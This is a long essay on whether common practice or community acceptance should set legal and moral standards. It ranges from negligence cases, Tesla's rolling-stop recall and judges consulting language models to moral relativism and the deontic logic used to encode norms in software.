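The House of Lords limited courts' deference to professional opinion in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a hospital doctor failed to come when a nurse called her about his breathing. The doctor argued that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that decision would have been acceptable. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may reject expert opinion that lacks a logical basis or has not weighed the risks against the benefits, though he expected this to be rare. The boy's family lost because the hospital's experts had given reasons that withstood scrutiny.

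American courts have occasionally found professionals negligent even when they followed common practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), experts on both sides agreed that eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. The Supreme Court of Washington still found the defendants negligent, because the test was cheap and harmless and the patient had lost much of her sight.

| Matter | What common practice does | Who can depart from it or overrule it |
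| --- | --- | --- |
| Dealings between states | Makes law, if states also accept it as law | States, by treaty |
| Trade contracts | Helps to settle what the terms mean | The parties, by writing something else |
| Ordinary negligence | Serves as evidence of reasonable care | The judge or jury |
| Medical treatment in England | Protects a doctor if a responsible body of doctors accepts it | A judge, if the opinion behind it has no logical basis |
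| Warning patients of risks in the UK | Carries little weight since 2015 | A court, by asking what a reasonable patient would want to know |
| Company accounts in the US | Carries little weight unless a standards board adopts it | The board, and a jury in a fraud trial |

US accounting rules are still called "generally accepted accounting principles", although a board has issued them since 1973. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), eight experts testified that accountants on trial for fraud had followed the accepted standards. The appeal court allowed the jury to treat this testimony as persuasive but not conclusive.

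The differences depend partly on who is harmed by a bad practice. A trader who dislikes a usage can contract out of it, and will be a buyer in one deal and a seller in the next. The tug company saved the price of a radio, but the barges and coal it put at risk belonged to others. Bad medical practice also harms people other than those who follow it, which would seem to justify stricter control by the courts. But judges know much less about anaesthetics than about whether a radio is worth buying. Deciding whether a patient should be told about a risk doesn't require medical expertise, which is a good reason for the UK Supreme Court's 2015 decision to stop leaving that question to doctors.

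### What people mean by "reasonable"

Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and the law also uses "reasonable" to set deadlines, fees and notice periods. Lawyers disagree about whether the word means what people usually do or what they ought to do. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested how ordinary people, who might serve on a jury, use the word. He adapted Bear and Knobe's method for studying "normal".

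In the first experiment, 48 people recruited online said what amounts would be reasonable for Bear and Knobe's 20 items, such as hours of television in a day. Tobia compared their mean answers with the averages and ideals that Bear and Knobe's own participants had given. In the second, 59 people answered the same questions after reading instructions to imagine serving on a jury. For the third, he wrote 13 items closer to real disputes, such as how long someone may take to accept a business contract. He divided 217 people into four groups, which gave average, ideal, reasonable or legally reasonable amounts. The last group read the jury instructions.

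| Question | Items where the answer lay between average and ideal | Weight of the average | Weight of the ideal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable, everyday items | 17 of 20 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Legally reasonable, everyday items | 18 of 20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Reasonable, legal items | 11 of 13 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Legally reasonable, legal items | 11 of 13 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The weights are regression coefficients, which measure how closely the answers followed averages and ideals when Tobia considered both together. About a third of the answers would have fallen between the average and the ideal by chance. People thought the average wait for a criminal trial was 17 weeks and the ideal wait was 7, and they considered 10 weeks legally reasonable.

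Tobia concluded that "reasonable" mixes the usual with the ideal, which is well supported for everyday items. On the legal items, people stayed much closer to the ideal, and without the jury instructions the average made no significant difference by Tobia's strict criterion. In that condition, his measure of evidence favoured the mixture over the ideal alone by only about 2 to 1, compared with over 1,000 to 1 in each of the other conditions. The average mattered again when people were given the jury instructions, which supports his conclusion because that condition is closest to what jurors do.

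One rival explanation is that people consider only ideals and, knowing that others disagree, take the mean of the different ideals. Someone who thinks others would allow four, five or six weeks for returning a product might settle on five. Tobia replies that such answers would fall on either side of the ideal about equally often, but the actual answers nearly always fell on the side of the average.

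His analysis is more vulnerable on another point, because it uses the mean answers of groups. If 30% of people took "reasonable" to mean average and answered 17 weeks, and 70% took it to mean ideal and answered 7, the mean would be exactly 10, the same as if each person had combined the two meanings and answered 10. A jury divided in this way would argue about what the word means, while jurors who each combined the two meanings would mostly agree.

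Even if everyone mixes the two, courts would not have to follow them. Tobia quotes Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court, who thought it pointless to have real bus passengers testify about what the law's imaginary "man on the Clapham omnibus" would do, since the court applies a legal standard. Critics also object that a purely statistical standard would excuse any carelessness or racism that was common enough. This objection applies less to a mixed standard, but common racism would still shift that standard toward excusing racism.

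The legal philosopher Felipe Jiménez objects that a theory of legal concepts should look mainly to the judgements of legal officials, not laypeople. Tobia, in *Experimental Jurisprudence*, replies that most legal philosophers aren't officials either, so they would have to stop relying on their own intuitions. He adds that researchers can run experiments on judges, as some have. The objection is weaker still for "reasonable" as long as jurors decide what counts as reasonable, because predicting their verdicts requires knowing how laypeople use the word.

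### Rolling through stop signs

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping, which Americans call a "California stop". In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to its Full Self-Driving software, which a limited group of owners was then testing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes how it worked. A car could go through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles an hour without stopping. It could do this only if the owner had switched the function on, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less, and the car was already moving slowly, with good visibility and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby.

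A careful driver might give roughly these conditions for rolling through a stop sign. A San Francisco resident told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that she does it only when it's safe. But rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most states, according to Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system*. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the rolling-stop function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). The recall report gives the risk of collision as the reason and does not mention traffic law.

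A police officer who lets off a careful driver for rolling through a stop sign is making a decision about that driver and can be stricter with the next. Tesla had written the exception into software for tens of thousands of cars. At that scale, it was in effect proposing a new rule of the road. Musk may have been right that each rolling stop was safe, but the regulator had good reason to insist that legislatures decide on the rule.

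A second recall, of 362,758 cars, followed a year later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the software could infringe "local traffic laws or customs" in ways that might increase the risk of a collision. One of the report's examples is how long a car appears to stop at a stop sign when no one else is there. A car may break the law by stopping too briefly, or break custom and annoy the driver behind by stopping too long. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars.

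Waymo, which carries passengers in driverless cars, has given a better argument for imitating people. Its director of product management told the San Francisco Chronicle that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what others expect of human drivers, as SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports. Conventions rest on the same reasoning, which makes sense for merging or taking turns at a busy junction. It can't justify rolling through an empty junction, where there is hardly anyone to surprise, and Waymo told Bindley that its cars are designed to stop fully. But they now cross a double yellow line to get round a parked delivery truck, because the rule against crossing it conflicts with the rule against blocking traffic.

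NHTSA has since turned to traffic law. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas, described in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It had 58 reports of incidents, including cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Most of these look like plain errors, since no community of drivers accepts driving on the wrong side of the road. The "Mad Max" mode that Tesla revived the same month is closer to the rolling stop. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* mentions reports of cars in this mode speeding and rolling through stop signs. A year later NHTSA began to consider a petition, described in its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. The allegation rests on a few videos, and NHTSA has not yet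 ruled on it. If it's true, keeping up with traffic would be a poor defence, because the limit is there to protect children from ordinary drivers.

### A language model as a witness to usage

Judges often give the words of a statute or contract their ordinary meaning. Common usage has a much better claim to be the standard here, since what a word like "landscaping" means depends on how English speakers use it. Judges have traditionally consulted dictionaries and their own sense of the language. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court suggested that they might also consult language models.

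James Snell, a landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After someone was hurt on it, he wanted his insurer to defend him, and they disputed whether the work counted as "landscaping" under his policy. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both told Judge Newsom that it could, but their answers did not affect the result. Snell lost because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment (Colorado Lawyer, 2026).

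EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024) reproduces the separate opinion in which Newsom cautiously proposed that courts consider whether models might inform their reading. He argued that models learn from vast amounts of ordinary writing, take account of context, and are cheaper and easier to use than surveys or searches of large text collections. He also warned that models can produce fabricated information, that they may under-represent people whose speech rarely reaches the internet, and that lawyers could keep rewording a question until they liked the answer.

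Newsom returned to the subject a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*, where a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter. The robber's sentence would increase if he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Dictionaries define the two words separately, but a judge can ask a model about the whole phrase. Newsom repeatedly asked models the same question and got slightly different answers. According to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, this didn't trouble him, because the answers agreed in substance and differed only as everyday speech does.

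Asking one model many times is more like questioning one speaker repeatedly than polling many speakers. The answers may agree because English speakers agree, or because the model has a fixed habit that few speakers share. To find out which, researchers have to vary the question and compare the model's answers with those of real people. Jonathan Choi did this in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), and found that models' judgements changed a good deal with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. He also found that the further training given to aligned models, the kind judges use, can move their answers away from ordinary usage. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues likewise found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion, and that models' judgements matched people's only weakly to moderately.

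These results count against asking a chatbot one question and quoting the reply. They count much less against Newsom's broader idea, since a court could require several wordings, several models and a check against a survey. Those safeguards would remove most of the method's cost advantage, though, and the court would be relying mainly on the survey. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) describes the appeal of the simpler method to a judge whose dictionaries and precedents have not settled a question, and who would like to put it to some "synthetic super-genius". For evidence of usage, however, the judge needs a reliable record of how people talk rather than exceptional intelligence.

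Some judges have used AI models for more than the meaning of words. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a dissenting judge in Washington, D.C. cited ChatGPT's answer as a sign that people commonly know it is harmful to leave a dog in a car on a very hot day. A model's answer is harder to check as evidence of what people believe than as evidence of what a word means, since the model may give a correct answer that most people don't know.

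Even perfect evidence of how people use a phrase might not help a defendant. In *Deleon*, the court had to follow its own earlier decisions about what "physically restrained" covers, whether or not its judges agreed with them.

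## Whether a community's acceptance makes conduct right

When a court relies on the usage of a trade to settle what a contract means, it decides what the law requires of two traders. Some anthropologists and philosophers have made the much larger claim that a community's acceptance settles what is morally right for its members. If so, a driver could find out the right speed past a school by asking residents what speed they tolerate. On the road with four numbers, the answer would be 60, even if children cross where drivers see them late.

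### The normal and the good

*Anthropology and the Abnormal*, by the American anthropologist Ruth Benedict (1934), describes conduct that earned respect elsewhere but that American doctors would treat as a symptom. Among the Shasta of California, women who fell into trances became healers and advisers with great authority. On the Melanesian island of Dobu, people feared poison so much that no woman left her cooking pot unwatched. One man there enjoyed work and liked to help others. His neighbours thought he was crazy and couldn't mention him without laughing.

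Benedict compared cultures to languages. Each language uses only a few of the speech sounds people can make, and she thought each society likewise selects some of the ways people can behave and builds its institutions on them. People whose temperament doesn't suit the selection become that society's deviants. She concluded that the normal is a variant of the good, since it is what a society has approved. She wrote that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

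That phrase combines habit and approval, which can occur separately. In an office where everyone takes bribes and everyone disapproves of it, bribery is a habit but not an approved one. What a community approves of can also differ from what is good. The neighbours' laughter shows that Dobuans disapproved of the helpful man, but it hardly shows that he should have stopped helping.

Benedict didn't keep to her own definition. She urged societies to be more tolerant of their unusual members, though an intolerant society doesn't approve of such tolerance. She also thought that the arrogant egoists whom Western society honours were probably more warped than many patients in its asylums. And she allowed that all human beings might share some minimum of right and wrong, though researchers had not yet collected the evidence needed to identify it.

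### The argument from differing codes

People who reason from cultural differences to relativism usually have something like this in mind:

1. Communities accept different moral codes.
2. So no code is correct or mistaken by any standard independent of all of them.
3. So conduct is right in a community if, and only if, that community's code accepts it.
4. So nobody should condemn what another community accepts.

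In *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, the philosopher James Rachels objected that differences in what communities accept don't show that acceptance makes conduct right. He used a story from Herodotus, in which a Persian king asked some Greeks what it would take for them to eat their dead fathers, and asked some Callatians, who did eat theirs, what it would take for them to burn the bodies. Both groups were horrified, but one of them could still have been mistaken. Similarly, societies have disagreed about whether the earth is flat, and it doesn't follow that the earth has no shape.

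Rachels also thought that moral codes differ less than they seem to. Some people refuse to eat cows because a cow may be somebody's reincarnated grandmother. They share our view that eating a grandmother is wrong, but they believe in reincarnation. Some Arctic peoples used to kill healthy babies, but food was scarce, a mother nursed each child for four years or more, and she could carry only one as the family moved. Parents first looked for someone to adopt the baby. Rachels added that every lasting society needs a rule against murder, because people who could kill one another freely would never feel safe enough to live together. This argument proves less than he suggests, since a society can survive while protecting only its own members. In one of Benedict's examples, from the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast of North America, a chief whose son had died would visit another man and kill him,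 though that man had nothing to do with the death.

The comparison with the earth's shape doesn't refute relativism either, because people know how to settle a dispute about geography. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, David Velleman bases the case for relativism on the observations that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has shown one set to be valid for everyone. He accepts that these observations don't prove relativism, but they make it reasonable to ask whether, without a universally valid morality, several moralities could each be valid locally or none would be valid at all.

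That last possibility is a problem for the third claim. If no independent standard exists, perhaps nothing is right anywhere. Someone who stops believing in witches doesn't conclude that there are witches wherever people believe in them, so a relativist has to explain why a community's acceptance would make conduct right there.

In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), the philosopher Gilbert Harman showed that a real difference in duties may not support relativism. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, but both may be following one principle, that people should drive on the side that law and custom designate. Much of etiquette works this way. Harman also doubted that "conduct is wrong if the group thinks it is" counts as relativism, since it looks like a moral principle meant for everybody, and he found it implausible anyway.

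### Reformers and overlapping communities

If acceptance makes conduct right, anyone who opposes an accepted practice is mistaken until enough people agree with her. In Rachels's example, an Indian woman who wonders whether the caste system is just would only have to check whether it conforms to her society's code. Suppose she campaigns against the caste system and eventually wins over the majority. Her view would then become correct, even though the system itself had not changed.

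A relativist can account for reformers who hold a society to ideals it already professes, as Martin Luther King did when he cited the American Declaration of Independence against segregation. But under relativism, a reformer whose society professes no such ideal would have nothing to appeal to.

It is often unclear whose acceptance should count. In 1994 Fauziya Kassindja, aged 17, fled Togo to escape excision, the cutting of a girl's genitals. Her father had opposed the practice, and his wealth had allowed him to protect her four older sisters. After he died, her aunt arranged a marriage for her and prepared to have her excised. Her mother and eldest sister helped her get away, and the United States eventually gave her asylum. Her household, her wider family and the country she fled to did not all agree about excision. To apply the relativist's rule, we would first have to choose a reference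 community, meaning the people whose conduct and opinions settle whether a norm holds, and the rule provides no way to choose one.

Rachels suggests on the relativists' behalf that people are subject to the code of the place they are in. On this view, German soldiers who entered Poland in 1939 had to obey Polish norms, which forbade massacring Poles. This avoids the conclusion that the massacres were right, but it requires a rule about territory that holds everywhere, even in countries that reject it. The rule also implies that excision could have been right for Kassindja in Togo and wrong once she landed in New Jersey.

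Minorities are in a worse position, because a majority can accept a practice that harms only other people. Slavery is the clearest case. If slaves count as members of the community, the community may not accept slavery. If they don't count, the community has excluded the people most likely to object, and everybody else's agreement is poor evidence that the exclusion was fair.

### Relativism without majority rule

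The philosophers who defend relativism most carefully don't hold that whatever a majority accepts is right. A case from the Canadian philosopher David Copp helps to compare their views. Nearly everyone in a society firmly condemns birth control, although the society would do better with a code that permits it. A nurse there gives out contraceptives.

Harman treats morality as the product of agreements, plans and conventions among people. According to the encyclopedia entry *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, he thinks a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or rejects it only out of ignorance. His relativism about such demands has an exact form. There can be two people, A and B, and a demand D, such that:

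- A is subject to D and B is not;
- B is subject to some moral demands;
- no further demand on both of them explains this difference, given their situations.

Harman is also inclined to think that "wrong" works like "tall". A man may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is simply tall.

On this account, the nurse does nothing wrong relative to her own morality if she understands her neighbours' demand and still rejects it, however many of them make it. But the same is true of a slave owner who accepts no demand to respect his slaves and isn't ignorant of anything relevant. Other people can condemn slavery by their own standards, and can stop him, but they can't say that he is subject to a demand he has never accepted.

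Harman considers the objection that his view turns real disputes into misunderstandings. If the nurse means "permitted by my standards" and her neighbours mean "forbidden by ours", both can be right, yet they think they disagree. Charles Stevenson, an earlier American philosopher, held that people in such disputes disagree in attitude. The nurse favours something that her neighbours oppose, so they could still disagree even if neither side had a false belief.

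In *Natural Moralities*, Wong argues that different traditions can have different true moralities, all of them answers to the question of how people can live together. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he starts from moral ambivalence: people on both sides of a dispute often share the same basic values but disagree about which matter more. For instance, one tradition may put family ties first, while another puts a person's freedom to choose first. Wong argues that facts about human beings and what they need to flourish rule out some moralities, but still allow more than one.

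Wong's answer to the nurse therefore depends on those limits. If women can't live flourishing lives under the ban, she may be right and everyone else wrong. If the ban and its repeal both fall within the limits, she is proposing a different acceptable way to live and can't say that her neighbours' morality is false. This seems a sensible way to treat many disputes about family duty, though much depends on how demanding the limits are. Caste societies have lasted for centuries, so requiring only that people cooperate wouldn't exclude them. The limits also have to give the flourishing of people at the bottom as much weight as anyone else's.

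In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp explains that a moral proposition such as "Torture is wrong" is true if the standard behind it, "Do not torture anyone!", has the right kind of authority. The standard itself can't be true. In etiquette, a standard such as the one against wearing hats indoors may have authority simply because people generally follow it. A moral standard has to belong to the code that, if generally accepted in the society, would best enable the society to meet its needs and promote its non-moral values. Copp first defined this as the code the society would be rational to choose, but dropped rational choice from the definition when David Braybrooke pointed out that the theory didn't need it.

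Copp can therefore say that the nurse is right even if she is the only person in the country who thinks so. Whether she is right depends on how the society would fare under each code, and its members can be wrong about that. He accepts that wrongness is always relative to a society, much as an object's weight is relative to a gravitational field. But he thinks all societies have the same needs, so he expects their justified codes to be largely alike. Copp (1997) argues in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* that some things can still be wrong without qualification.

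Copp's theory is weaker on the treatment of minorities. The philosopher Anton Leist charged it with "nasty" implications. Copp holds that a society can't meet its own needs unless it enables its members to meet theirs, which is plausible for most members. But a society might do well enough while mistreating a small group, and it would be odd to have to study the society's prospects before calling the mistreatment wrong. The theory also leaves Hume's gap open, since someone can grant that a code helps her society and still ask why she should obey it. Copp replies that morality gets its authority from helping people live together, and he admits that this short answer is dogmatic.

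### Would it be wrong if nobody forbade it?

Psychologists have tested some of the claims that relativists and their critics make about how people ordinarily think of right and wrong. In the 1970s Elliott Turiel developed a method for telling moral rules from conventional ones. A researcher describes a child who breaks a rule, for example by pulling another child's hair or by talking in class without permission. She asks how bad this is, whether it would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong in other places, and why.

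In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues summarise about twenty-five years of results. Children as young as three and a half typically said that hurting someone was serious, and that it would still be wrong elsewhere or without a rule against it. They thought talking out of turn was less serious, and that whether it was wrong depended on the rule. Researchers found much the same pattern in adults and in many countries. So even small children don't treat every rule as a convention, like which side of the road to drive on.

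Other results fitted less well. In traditional Arab villages in Israel, children judged mixed bathing and calling a teacher by his first name much as children elsewhere judged hitting. Some Orthodox Jewish children in the United States thought that certain religious rules didn't depend on any authority, although breaking them hurt nobody. This may be because people see harm where a researcher sees none. Royzman and colleagues (2011) cite an earlier experiment on two supposedly harmless acts, spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings. Concern about harm, broadly understood, predicted whether people treated these acts as moral matters better than disgust or similar feelings did.

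Kelly and colleagues tested whether people always treat harmful acts as wrong, whatever an authority says. They noticed that earlier researchers had kept asking about playground offences, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They recruited 1,635 adults online and randomly gave each person one of nine pairs of stories, in one of two orders. Participants said whether the act was "OK" and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. In six of the pairs, an authority allowed the act in one version and prohibited it in the other.

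| Act | OK when allowed | OK when prohibited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical abuse in commando training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abuse of prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

These figures refute the claim that people always judge harmful acts independently of authority, but they don't show that people usually let authority decide. In four of the six cases, most participants condemned the act even when it was allowed. The design also makes some of the judgments hard to interpret. A teacher who spanks a pupil against the law and her principal's orders has disobeyed as well as hit a child, so some participants may have condemned the disobedience. Those who accepted harsh commando training may have thought it prepared soldiers for capture, as the story suggested. If so, they were weighing a harm against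 a benefit rather than deferring to an order.

Another pair of cases comes closer to the relativist's claim. Participants read about a ship's officer, Mr. Williams, who gave a drunken sailor five lashes, either in 2004 or three hundred years ago, when almost everyone thought whipping was appropriate. Many more people accepted it in the past. But participants who were asked "Is it OK for Mr. Williams to whip the sailor?" could have been judging the whipping or Mr. Williams. It is reasonable to blame a man less for a cruelty that everyone around him approved of, but their approval doesn't make the lashes less cruel. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11% accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% accepted in the American South.

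Participants also judged a custom like that of Herodotus's Callatians, eating parts of dead relatives at funerals. When this was a foreign culture's tradition, 74% thought it was OK, but only 56% did when a small group in Northern California had the same ritual. Relativism about funerals is easier to defend than relativism about whipping, because nobody is hurt and the act's meaning depends on how the mourners understand it.

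The experiments can't settle whether any act is wrong regardless of what people accept, because they only measure children's opinions. Even if every child in the world thought that hitting was wrong everywhere, that wouldn't prove they were right.

### What a survey of moral opinion can settle

Suppose a careful survey finds that 90% of adults in the nurse's country condemn birth control. Then it is true that the community has an injunctive norm against it. The nurse can expect blame for providing it and may lose her job. Giving out contraceptives openly will also distress many of her patients' families, which is a reason for tact whether or not the families are right.

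The 90% might also be evidence that birth control really is wrong, as the agreement of many witnesses is evidence of what happened. The strength of this evidence depends on how people reached their opinions. The agreement of ten thousand people would deserve to be taken seriously if each had considered the question with good information, but it would count for little more than the opinions of a few if the rest had copied them. The experiments by Lindström and colleagues suggest that people do judge behaviour more favourably when it is common. Some respondents may also have said only what they thought others wanted to hear.

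Even the careful relativists would need to know more than what people condemn. Harman would ask whether the nurse accepts the prohibition, Wong whether women can flourish under it, and Copp how the country would fare without it. A larger and more accurate survey wouldn't answer these questions.

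## Writing norms as formal rules

A programmer who knows a community's norms from a survey or a statute book still has to put them in a form that a program can apply to new cases. Some programs learn norms from people's ratings or from sanctions, without written rules. The older method is to write each norm as a sentence in a logical language and have a program called a symbolic reasoner work out what follows.

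### Cases and solutions

In *Normative Systems* (1971), Alchourrón and Bulygin defined a normative system as a set of sentences whose logical consequences connect some cases with solutions. A case is a combination of circumstances, and a solution is a verdict that some act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In *Rules as arguments* (2017), Gomes calls their definition the standard model for representing inference from legal rules.

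*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses two traffic rules: drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at a red light if it is safe. The rules depend on whether the light is red, whether the driver is turning right, and whether it is safe, which gives eight cases. In three of the four cases with a red light, the driver must not proceed. In the fourth, where she is turning right and it is safe, one rule forbids what the other permits. In the four cases without a red light, the rules give no solution, which Alchourrón and Bulygin called a gap. A program can check every case and find such gaps and conflicts before any driver meets them.

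How to handle a gap in the rules is less obvious. "The driver may proceed at a green light" can mean that no rule forbids it or that some rule permits it. Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguished the logic of norms from the logic of norm statements, which describe what a system of norms contains, and Åqvist has worked out formal versions of both. In the logic of norm statements, a system can leave an act unforbidden without permitting it. A machine that treats every unforbidden act as permitted may do things its programmers forgot to forbid, while one that requires explicit permission will wait at a green light unless a rule allows it to proceed.

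Computer scientists usually divide a normative system into parts. Neufeld's definition has three:

- **Regulative norms** oblige, forbid or permit something.
- **Constitutive norms** settle what counts as what.
- **A priority relation** settles which norm prevails in a conflict.

The traffic example needs a constitutive norm stating that turning right counts as proceeding. People hardly notice this step, but without it the program would not flag a right turn at a red light in heavy traffic. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of a shop, where leaving with an unpaid item counts as stealing unless the person leaving is the manager. Without a definition like this, a program's ban on stealing has no effect.

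Neufeld also suggests a partial definition of safety, under which moving within a metre of another object is unsafe. A driver with a cyclist half a metre away is then no longer permitted to turn, which is the right result. But the definition would also rule out turning with a lamp-post 90 centimetres from the car, and it would not rule out turning when a child five metres away is running towards the crossing. Neufeld acknowledges that defining safety may require many such conditions.

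### The logic of obligation

Von Wright founded modern deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, with a paper in 1951. It adds operators to ordinary logic: O(*p*) for "*p* is obligatory", P(*p*) for "*p* is permitted" and F(*p*) for "*p* is forbidden". One of them is enough to define the others:

$$P(p) = \neg O(\neg p) \qquad\qquad F(p) = O(\neg p)$$

In the standard version, *p* is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, meaning every way things could go in which everyone does what they should. It is permitted if it is true in at least one ideal world. So whatever is obligatory is also permitted, as long as an ideal world exists.

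This simple picture has some odd results. If someone ought to post a letter, she posts it in every ideal world, so in every ideal world she posts it or burns it. It follows that she ought to post it or burn it, and she can meet this second duty by burning the letter. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed this out in 1941. Permission has the opposite problem. Someone who hears "You may have an apple or a banana" will conclude that she may have an apple, but the standard logic doesn't support this inference, because the premise is true if she has a banana in just one ideal world.

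### Exceptions and violations

Rules about what is normal need a different logic, because people draw conclusions from them and then take the conclusions back. In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed default rules, which have this form:

$$\frac{\text{prerequisite} : \text{justification}}{\text{conclusion}}$$

The program may draw a rule's conclusion if the prerequisite is true and the justification is consistent with everything known so far. For "a car is normally in its own lane", the prerequisite is that something is a car, and the justification and conclusion are both that it is in its own lane. For "a driver ought to keep to her own lane unless she is overtaking", the conclusion is an obligation, and the justification includes that she is not overtaking.

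The two rules lead a program to different conclusions about a car that strays.

| What the program knows | "Normally in its own lane" | "Ought to be in its own lane, unless overtaking" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is a car | The program expects it in its own lane | The driver has a duty to be there |
| It is in the oncoming lane, and the driver is reading a message | The expectation goes | The duty stands, and the driver has broken it |
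| It is in the oncoming lane, overtaking a parked van | The expectation goes | The duty goes, and nobody has broken anything |

If a programmer writes a norm as a statement of what is normal, the program treats every violation as an exception. The driver who is overtaking is an exception, so the rule doesn't apply to her, while the driver who is reading violates a rule that still applies. A program with only the "normally" rule can't distinguish them, because both cars behave differently from what it predicts.

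In *Representing Knowledge about Norms*, Kayser and Nouioua use this lane rule to analyse accident reports that drivers sent to a French insurer. In one report, a driver turning right met a Mr L., whose car was partly in the wrong lane because he was overtaking a parked vehicle. The lane rule doesn't apply to Mr L., so he wasn't at fault just for being in that lane. But under another of their rules, drivers who meet head-on in one lane must stop, and Mr L. was going too fast to do so.

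Kayser and Nouioua connect duties to predictions with another default, that drivers normally do what they must. When a driver doesn't, the program drops the prediction and keeps the duty. This default would often be wrong on the road where the limit is 50 and the average speed is 57. Inferring what drivers must do from what they normally do would be worse, because the program would then raise the limit whenever people broke it.

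Even when someone has a good reason to depart from a norm, it may be unclear whether to record an exception. Alcaraz describes two ways to treat an obligation that comes with a permission not to fulfil it in certain circumstances. In the first, a person who uses the permission still violates the obligation, though excusably. In the second, which Alcaraz takes from Marek Sergot and Henry Prakken, the permission creates an exception, so there is no violation. Each seems right for some norms. A man who misses lunch with a friend because he stopped to help an injured cyclist owes the friend an explanation, but a driver who overtakes a parked van doesn't owe anyone an explanation. The programmer has to know which response the community expects.

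### Duties that follow a breach

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle in 1963 that shows how badly the standard logic handles violations. All four of these sentences can be true together:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

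If *g* stands for going and *t* for telling, the natural translations are O(*g*), O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O(¬*t*) and ¬*g*. The first means that Jones goes in every ideal world. The second means that he tells his neighbours in every ideal world where he goes, so O(*t*) follows. But the third and fourth together give O(¬*t*). Jones therefore ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, which the standard logic counts as a contradiction.

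Moving the operators doesn't help, because one of the four sentences then follows from another, which isn't so in English. If we write the second sentence as *g* → O(*t*), to match the third, it is true merely because Jones stays at home, since in ordinary logic a conditional with a false first part is true. If we write the third as O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), to match the second, it follows from the first sentence alone, since Jones goes in every ideal world. So does the absurd O(¬*g* → *t*), which means that he should promise to come if he is staying at home.

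The trouble is that ideal worlds contain no breaches, so they give no guidance about what to do after one. A common repair ranks all the outcomes instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal. For Jones the ranking might be:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and doesn't tell them he is coming.
4. He stays at home after telling them he is coming.

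A conditional obligation O(*q* | *p*) then means that *q* is true in the best outcomes where *p* is true. The best outcome overall is that Jones goes and tells them he is coming. Among the outcomes where he stays at home, the best is that he doesn't tell them he is coming. The two duties are now consistent, but the program still has to determine when the second one applies. If Jones has decided to stay in but could still catch the last bus, he ought to catch it and tell them he is coming. The duty not to tell them applies only once that bus has gone.

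Apologies, fines, compensation and the duty to stop after a collision all depend on an earlier breach. If a program treated the breach as an exception, it would cancel the original duty and leave nothing to apologise for. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) explains that defeasible deontic logic, which combines deontic operators with rules that admit exceptions, therefore includes compensatory obligations for such cases.

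### When norms conflict

Programmers have borrowed three maxims from lawyers for settling conflicts between norms: prefer the more specific one, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) imagine a woman who says "Do not help me cook" and, some weeks later, "Help me cook these vegetables."

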